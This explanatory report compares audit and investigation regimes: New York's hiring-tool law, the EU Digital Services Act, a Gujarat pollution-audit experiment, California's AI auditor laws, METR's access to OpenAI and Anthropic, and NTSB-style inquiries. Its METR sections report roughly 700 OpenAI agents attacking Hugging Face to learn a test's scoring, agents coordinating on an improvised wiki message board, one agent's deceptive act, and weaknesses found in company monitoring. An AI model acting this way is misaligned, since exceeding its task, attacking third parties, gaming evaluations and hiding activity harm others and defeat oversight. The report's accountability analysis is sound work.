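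*Null Compliance* attributed the weak enforcement partly to the law itself, which it said gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller disagreed and found that the law allowed such investigations but that the department rarely used them, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

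### What has changed since the review

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and consult the city's technology office when it reviews an audit. But it declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state had already found. It said its resources were limited and there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because the department had hardly looked for such evidence.

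As of late August 2026, lawyers still said enforcement would get tougher if the department kept its promises (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The city has meanwhile ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

Other states have not copied the audit requirement. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to tell people about the tools but not to audit them, though courts may consider evidence of bias testing. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, but it does not require an audit either.

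*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) found that Local Law 144 led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. Whether this made hiring fairer is unknown, because the law doesn't require bias audits of the human decisions that replaced the software.

### Audits and data access under the EU's Digital Services Act

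The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform chooses the auditor and pays for the audit, but the fee must not depend on the result. Unlike New York's employers, platforms have to respond in writing to the auditor's recommendations and explain any they reject.

The act also lets researchers examine a platform without being hired by it. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks the applicant's independence and the study's purpose, and then the platform must supply the data. Outsiders can use this data to test an auditor's conclusions.

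The first audit reports came out in late 2024 and included negative findings on some obligations. Researchers have been able to request non-public data only since October 2025. The best-known penalty under the act, the fine on X, came from an investigation that the European Commission opened in December 2023, before any of these audits were public, so the audits did not prompt it. They may still have led platforms to fix problems.

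### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

New York and the EU both let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, as almost every audit system does. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when the company neither chooses nor pays its auditor, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

In 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring certain factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air and water, and sent the results to the regulator. The factory hired the auditor and paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480). Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

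The experiment ran through the 2009 and 2010 audit years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose 233 of the plants for a new system, which worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
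4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without having told the auditors that this could happen. The researchers could then compare 1,118 audit readings from both groups with repeat checks of the same pollutants.

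| | Within the legal limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to repeat checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditors | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Plants in the new system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by about 80%.

The old reports looked like fabrication rather than careless measurement. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it. In the repeat checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

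In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned them to than at plants under the old system, so the new system didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, based on 1,439 readings. A standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary, so this is a modest but real difference. Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

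The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because most of the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

The evidence that the new system made auditors more honest is very strong. The evidence that it reduced pollution is somewhat weaker, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group strongly influenced the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect fell by almost half, to 0.11 standard deviations. They give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine, such as the plants' long records of violations.

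The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant under that system got all the parts at once. Paying auditors for accuracy probably helped, since the pollution they reported jumped when it began. The gains might not have lasted beyond two years, because factories or auditors could eventually have learned to bribe the people who did the repeat checks.

### Which features could work for AI

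A regulator in any field could assign auditors at random and pay them from a central fund. For AI, it could charge developers a fee and choose from a list of approved auditors. The main difficulty would be finding enough auditors, because auditing an advanced AI model requires scarce skills and time to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of effort, as in financial auditing. Longer assignments would make sense for AI too.

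The fund would also have to cover a lot of computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on California senator Jerry McNerney's website. An investigator who depends on such a gift may find it harder to publish a conclusion the company dislikes, even if the company attaches no conditions.

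Repeat checks are harder for AI audits than for chimney tests because two AI auditors might not be measuring the same thing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that even Local Law 144, which prescribes a formula, leaves the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore reach different results.

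Some AI audits produce a number that a second auditor could recalculate, such as an impact ratio based on the employer's records. This would catch simple errors like those Gerchick and colleagues found in audits where the selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants in the same table. It would not catch a bad choice of data unless the second auditor could also see what the first had left out.

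The same approach could work for failures in ordinary use. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations in which people ask a chatbot about medical symptoms, and reports dangerous advice in 30. A second auditor applies the same written rules to another random 1,000 and finds it in 60. Chance would very rarely produce a difference this large, so the regulator would know that one of the audits needed investigating. The developer would have to give both auditors access to its logs, and it must not choose the conversations.

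In other audits, the auditor judges whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and there may be no number to check. People often disagree on such judgements, as MIT's two raters did on the severity of AI incidents. A regulator could give two auditors the same evidence and publish both opinions. But if the auditors disagreed, readers often couldn't tell whether one had been lenient or the question was hard.

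Honest audits also need consequences. Gujarat's regulator could close factories, and the factories most at risk of closure were the ones that cut their pollution. In New York, an employer that publishes an accurate impact ratio of 0.4 has complied with Local Law 144. Randomly assigning auditors there would probably improve the accuracy of the published figures more than it would improve the hiring tools.

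The benefits for AI might also be smaller than in Gujarat, where the old system was so corrupt that factories could buy a report for less than the measurements would have cost. No one has documented fabrication on that scale among AI auditors, but they have the same reason to please their clients. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards, and they found no published case of a tool failing.

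### California's new laws on AI auditors

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. The laws are meant to ensure that AI companies are not the only ones evaluating their technology, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

SB 813, by McNerney, creates an official status for qualified auditors, called "independent verification organizations". The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor qualifies. But the law explicitly does not require any company to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). McNerney also calls the system voluntary in a press release on the California State Senate website.

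AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates the auditors. From January 1, 2029, only auditors on a state register may audit AI systems for the controls needed to comply with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone will be able to report an auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the register.

The table compares these laws with the other audit systems.

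| | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings |
| Local Law 144 | Employer or the tool's vendor | Employer or vendor | City can review audits but rarely has |
| Digital Services Act | Platform | Platform | Commission can investigate; researchers can request data |
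| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Company, if it wants an audit | Company | State can investigate auditors; no repeat checks required |

California's laws do address conflicts of interest. A designated organization may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the outcome. A company that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year, so an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

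An auditor also may not negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from working for the company for a year afterwards. The enacted version dropped that ban, so an auditor can still hope for a job offer from the company as soon as the audit ends.

SB 813 gives companies a reason to seek an audit and to prefer a lenient one. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court may consider that the system was audited to the state's standards, although this doesn't settle the case. The public may learn little about failures. Designated organizations must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company.

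According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write standards for the AI systems themselves, including "advanced safety standards" that went beyond legal compliance. The final law mostly sets standards for the auditors, though Newsom's November recommendations would add independent testing of models.

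The Government Operations Agency could adopt the Gujarat experiment's random repeat checks without waiting for new legislation. SB 813 lists the minimum that the agency must consider when it designates an organization, and it appears to let the agency consider more. The agency could require applicants to accept these checks on any result that a second team can reproduce, and to keep the model version, test questions and scoring rules needed to do them. Companies would still choose and pay their auditors, but an auditor that skewed results in a company's favor would risk losing its designation.

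## Outside investigators inside OpenAI and Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that studied the Hugging Face intrusion, accepts free use of models from the AI companies it examines but takes no payment from them, so it has less reason than a paid auditor to please them. Each company still decides whether to give METR access, what to show it and, to some extent, what it may publish.

### The terms of the OpenAI investigation

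On July 29, 2026, eight days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, the company and METR agreed on an outside investigation. Two METR employees carried it out with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice to fill gaps they had pointed out, for a total of six days. They published their report on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

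OpenAI chose the period under study, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it and whether they worked together. These resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations the day before. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the hacking test had encouraged the behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well the company had investigated, so it covered almost none of OpenAI's own conduct.

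OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators were allowed to describe these terms, and they stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One removal they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main research model. OpenAI also limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning. Their confidential report had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the rest.

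### What they found and what they could not check

Hugging Face had recovered thousands of the agents' actions but could not read their reasoning. With OpenAI's records, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. People had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

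The investigators also found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Earlier accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had said the agents were trying to steal the answers. Many agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed, and the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs have this flaw. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

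Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already disclosed on August 5 that the agents had collaborated. OpenAI also drew on the investigators' work for its own report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between separate investigations. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report in advance or check its claims. To check them, OpenAI relied on outside advisers it had engaged, including the security firm CrowdStrike, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

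On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 records of individual agents. OpenAI had chosen these records by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators couldn't tell from them how many agents stayed out of the attack. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 records of agents that had used the main message board, whether or not they had attacked anyone.

Wijk and colleagues then picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Few records of AI failures come with a measurement of what share of the cases they capture. But OpenAI had supplied the messages too, and the check could not reveal agents that never used that board. The investigators also could not rule out that agents had altered the messages before OpenAI copied them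 on July 20, though they thought this unlikely.

The investigators interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not prompt the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. It once overlooked a large amount of data, and it described a plainly deceptive act by one of the attacking agents as fairly innocent. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Future investigators could reduce this risk by running a downloadable model from another developer on the same records,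 using the company's own computers so that nothing leaks.

### The German wiki

It is unclear whether the investigators knew that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. The investigators repeat this in a footnote that does not name the wiki. The public heard about the wiki nine days later from a different group of researchers.

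The investigation's terms would have excluded the wiki anyway. Most of the activity on it came before June 26, when the period OpenAI had chosen began. The last edits, on July 1 and 2, fell within that period, but the seven questions concerned only the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let the investigators see that attack in great detail but gave them no mandate to look for other incidents or to establish whether the agents had used their message board to attack anyone else.

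### Which failures each kind of access can reveal

| Access | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface: sending the model prompts, as any customer can | Errors that a tester can provoke | How often ordinary users meet them |
| Model internals: the calculations inside the model | Signs of concealment, such as a model recognizing a test without mentioning it | Whether anyone came to harm |
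| Usage logs: records of what users asked and what the model did | Failures that nobody reported, and how common they are | What users did afterwards, and anything the developer did not log |
| Staff interviews | Warnings that employees saw and ignored | Anything no employee noticed |
| Embedded staff: outsiders who work at the company for months | Weak routines, such as logs that nobody searches | Whatever the company puts off limits |

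A company can grant these kinds of access in any combination. At OpenAI, the investigators had logs and interviews but lacked even the most basic access to the main model. Usage logs are the most valuable for counting failures in real use, because the other kinds of access don't produce a failure rate.

Preparing records for outside investigators can itself uncover failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, before METR had found anything, staff assembling records for METR came across a set that the company's July scan of its hacking tests had missed. The set contained the fourth of Anthropic's known intrusions into other organizations' systems, which dated from January.

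Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It used software to narrow the records to 9.2 million and had Claude review those. An outsider would struggle to check this result, because six people each reading one record a minute, full-time, would need more than 600 years to read all the records. Outsiders could realistically reread a random sample of a few thousand, including some that the software had rejected. This would reveal a mistake the search made often, but probably not a single missed intrusion.

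### Tests before release and records of real use

Most outside access to AI companies has been for pre-release testing, in which evaluators give a model difficult or dangerous tasks and report what it can do. METR published such an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The main model in that attack was never meant for release, so a test tied to release would not have covered it.

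Outside investigators examine what models did beyond such tests much less often. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and two pre-release evaluations between October 2025 and November 2026. METR investigated one incident in that time, the attack on Hugging Face, and even that began as a test. None of the listed publications examines customers' conversations.

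METR has come closer to real use by studying the agents that companies use for their own work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and later three weeks attacking OpenAI's with a Redwood Research employee. They found new weaknesses in both. Such an exercise can show what kinds of misbehaviour a company's monitors would miss, but someone would have to read the logs to learn how much the monitors have already missed.

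### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic regularly publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews whether the evidence supports this. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR saw unpublished material and received written answers to more than two dozen questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). METR concluded that one section did not adequately support its claims and expected Anthropic to change the public version as a result (METR, 2026).

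Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

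Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, Anthropic misses more of its own failures than outsiders would assume, but readers can't tell how many more without seeing the examples. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The review was fairly quick and relied only on the internal report.

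In November METR published a much deeper study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers had access to internal data from August 12 to October 29 and interviewed about 15 key employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

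This shows what outsiders can correct when they see internal data, although it is not a count of failures. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR calculated a higher figure of 1.9 from test scores because it included models that Anthropic had not released. METR also judged that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

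METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models. METR may have influenced that decision, but Anthropic was already preparing its own analysis.

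### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the speed of its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, but not what the material was.

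Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that removing details makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR. That is a good reason to withhold a training method, but outsiders can't judge whether it covers everything Anthropic removed.

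Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should publish their evidence as well as their verdict. Rival companies could then copy safety practices that work, scientists with no stake in the industry could reach their own conclusions, and the public could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She believes the Hugging Face report, which she co-wrote, came fairly close to this, although it left out the investigators' prompts. The November study is much further from it, because a reader who doubts the estimate of twofold acceleration can examine the test scores but has to trust METR on much of the rest.

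### Can a guest be independent?

Under an arrangement announced in October, six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company laptops and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for decisions based on evidence it can't publish. The new terms give METR more freedom than it had.

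| METR's work | What it could see | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August | Agents' records and messages, nine researchers | Remove any non-public information |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | One internal report | Veto the review or remove any part |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed, November | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Remove any non-public information |
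| Embedded team at Anthropic, since October | Most of what risk staff can see | Remove narrowly defined categories; no veto |

The embedded team can also publicly dispute a removal, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed text. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

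CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that even METR's team cannot see customer data. That would exclude the conversations in which most failures in real use occur. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* instead says that Anthropic can remove customer data from METR's publications. If so, the team might be able to read some of it. Customers have a strong claim to privacy, but Anthropic could let the team search the logs and see only totals, or read conversations after software has removed the names.

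SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time and METR has too few people. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, although a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

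Wijk and colleagues, who investigated at OpenAI, acknowledge some of this pressure. They write that they knew a report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders after a serious incident, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and removals, but they stand by their conclusions. METR's record supports them to some extent. It has repeatedly criticized Anthropic in public, and Anthropic has since given it more access. It also called the company's report far from adequate, which a reviewer under the company's influence would be unlikely to do. But nobody knows what METR would have published if it had not needed companies to invite it back.

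Access by invitation also creates a selection effect, because a company that expects an embarrassing result can decline or choose a more lenient investigator. UA.News reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation. However, Nvidia and xAI are not on the list of companies with which METR has piloted risk assessments.

Voluntary access has been quick. METR and Redwood Research published four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI, while in October the European Union's AI Office was still sending OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the July incidents. Few people outside the companies could have analysed more than a thousand agents' records in four weeks, and OpenAI would probably not have given its models' raw reasoning to someone it distrusted. Confidentiality is also a concern. METR disclosed in August that attackers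 had stolen one of its access keys and, in a separate incident, probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Voluntary access is therefore useful, particularly right after an incident. But it is a poor way to judge which companies have the fewest failures, because the companies choose what outsiders examine.

### What governments can demand

The EU has the strongest powers. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to general-purpose models for evaluation, and order providers to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask a provider to restrict or recall a model. WSGR Data Advisor, the newsletter of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that a provider can be fined just for refusing access.

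The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and providers of models on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The exemption for pre-release research may be a more serious limit, because it could place the main model in the Hugging Face attack outside the office's authority. OpenAI chose to let METR study that model's records.

The AI Office could get the expertise it lacks from outside. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they would not need the company's invitation. METR already gives the office technical assistance.

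Britain's AI Security Institute tests models with their developers' cooperation. It reported an incident in which agents misbehaved during its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Because the institute runs the tests itself, it can keep its own record of what happened, but it still learns nothing about how customers use the models.

American officials have mostly relied on companies' promises. But Congress can demand documents, and thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. METR's full report on Anthropic's research already exists, so officials would not need to commission a new investigation. They could read the missing evidence in confidence and announce whether it supports METR's conclusions and whether Anthropic had good reason to remove it. The AI Office could probably request the same report under its power to demand documents.

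## Accident investigation boards and confidential reports from insiders

METR could investigate at OpenAI only because the company allowed it to. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents in the United States, does not need a company's permission to investigate. American aviation also has a confidential service through which pilots report their own mistakes, usually before anyone gets hurt. Several proposals for AI would copy one or both of these systems.

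### How the NTSB works

Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. That department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator whose work the board had to examine after a crash, so Congress made the board independent in 1974. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), the board had 412 employees in June 2025 and a yearly budget of $145 million. It must investigate every civil aviation accident but can choose which highway crashes to examine. It cannot write rules for transport companies or punish them.

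However, the federal statute, reproduced in FedLexGraph's *Chapter 11*, lets the board subpoena witnesses and records. The board does not decide who is legally at fault, and nobody may use its accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A company therefore risks less by being candid, although victims can still sue and gather evidence themselves.

With about 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, the board also relies on outside experts. NTSB's *The Party System* explains that the board can make a manufacturer or operator a "party" to an investigation. The company's engineers then help establish the facts under the board's direction and check the factual report for errors. The company may not send lawyers, and it takes no part in the analysis or writing the final report. It can submit its own theory of the cause, which the board makes public.

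This arrangement gives companies some influence. The Congressional Research Service (2006) noted concerns that companies were lobbying board officials over the wording of findings and that the board relied heavily on industry experts. Companies can also hide documents, and a subpoena is of little use if investigators don't know the documents exist. After a TWA Boeing 747 exploded near New York in 1996, Boeing told the board that it had no studies on whether vapour in the fuel tank could have ignited, but it had one on military versions of the plane.

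### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Uber, Arizona's transport department and Volvo, which built the car, were parties to the investigation.

Uber gave the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) its driving software's record of the trip. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses that record to reconstruct the last six seconds before the collision.

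| Seconds before impact | What the software took the woman for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
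| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. By the end of that second, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits. It was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown.

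The car first detected her from about 350 feet away. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped from 44 miles per hour in about 135 feet, even within the software's limits on braking. It would have had enough time to stop if the software had correctly identified her.

The employee told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that operated the system and that her phone was in her purse. The tablet's data showed she had not touched it for the last 19 minutes, and records from streaming services showed her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. Video from inside the car showed her looking down 23 times in the last three minutes.

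The board named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also examined why Uber had not prevented it. The company's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan. A few months before the crash, it had gone from two employees per car to one. It filmed the employees but seldom checked the footage, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, it caught 18 of them breaking the ban on phones in 11 months.

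Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its braking avoided the crash in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed that its sensors worked perfectly.

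A crash report would have contained very little of this. NHTSA only issued its reporting order in 2021, and the order would not have required Uber to explain how it supervised its employees. The board's investigators also checked some of Uber's data, such as the car's speed, against Volvo's separate recorders, and the two agreed, but they had no second source for how the software had classified the woman.

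The board's independence from the regulator also mattered, because NHTSA would have been less likely to find fault with itself. The board criticized NHTSA for not requiring or evaluating safety assessments from companies that test driverless cars, and it criticized Arizona for weak oversight.

### What changed after Tempe

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the Tempe crash, and Arizona suspended its permission to test a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles per hour, with two employees in each car and Volvo's emergency braking left on. The new software kept its record of an object's movements when it reclassified the object, and it no longer waited a second before braking. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software started braking more than four seconds before the original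 moment of impact and avoided the collision.

All these changes came before the board published its report in November 2019, 20 months after the crash. The board probably deserves part of the credit, because its investigators had told Uber about problems as they found them, but Uber had also carried out an internal review and commissioned an outside one.

Its six formal recommendations had less visible effect. In two of them, NTSB asked NHTSA to require any company testing driverless cars on public roads to submit a safety assessment, and to evaluate those assessments. NHTSA (2020) replied within three months, but NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still describes the assessments as voluntary and gives no closing date for either recommendation. In April 2024, after another developer had acquired Uber's self-driving division, NTSB closed its recommendation that Uber finish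 introducing a safety management system.

The board's recommendations are not binding, and agencies often don't carry them out. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of its recommendations to the FAA since 2000 had ended in what the board calls "unacceptable action" or had been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. The federal railway regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to an analysis described in *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026).

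Officials can respond quickly to a board's recommendations after a disaster. After a helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The final report, in January 2026, made 50 more recommendations. Six months later, the board's chair was still pressing for action on open recommendations (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy*).

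### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to TWA.

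The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, has no power to punish pilots or airlines. In 1976 it took over the collection of reports and set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard. Any name and contact details go on a detachable part of the form.
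2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the person with questions.
3. They remove identifying details from the report and return the detachable part, which serves as a receipt.
4. They alert airlines, manufacturers or the FAA to serious hazards, and add reports to a public database.

NASA does not give the FAA these reports, but the FAA may learn of a violation another way, such as from radar. The pilot can then show the receipt, and the FAA will waive the penalty. This protection covers only unintentional violations, excludes accidents and crimes, and is available once every five years. People may file as many reports as they like, and NASA receives roughly 100,000 in a normal year.

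These reports cannot show how often anything happens, because NASA does not know what share of events people report. Pilots have more reason to report a mistake that the FAA might discover than one that nobody else could have noticed, because the receipt protects them.

The reports do give a minimum for how often a problem occurs. From 1988 to 1994, NASA received 34,404 reports of planes that had flown past their assigned altitude, or about 13 a day. This was enough to show that the problem deserved attention, whatever the true number was.

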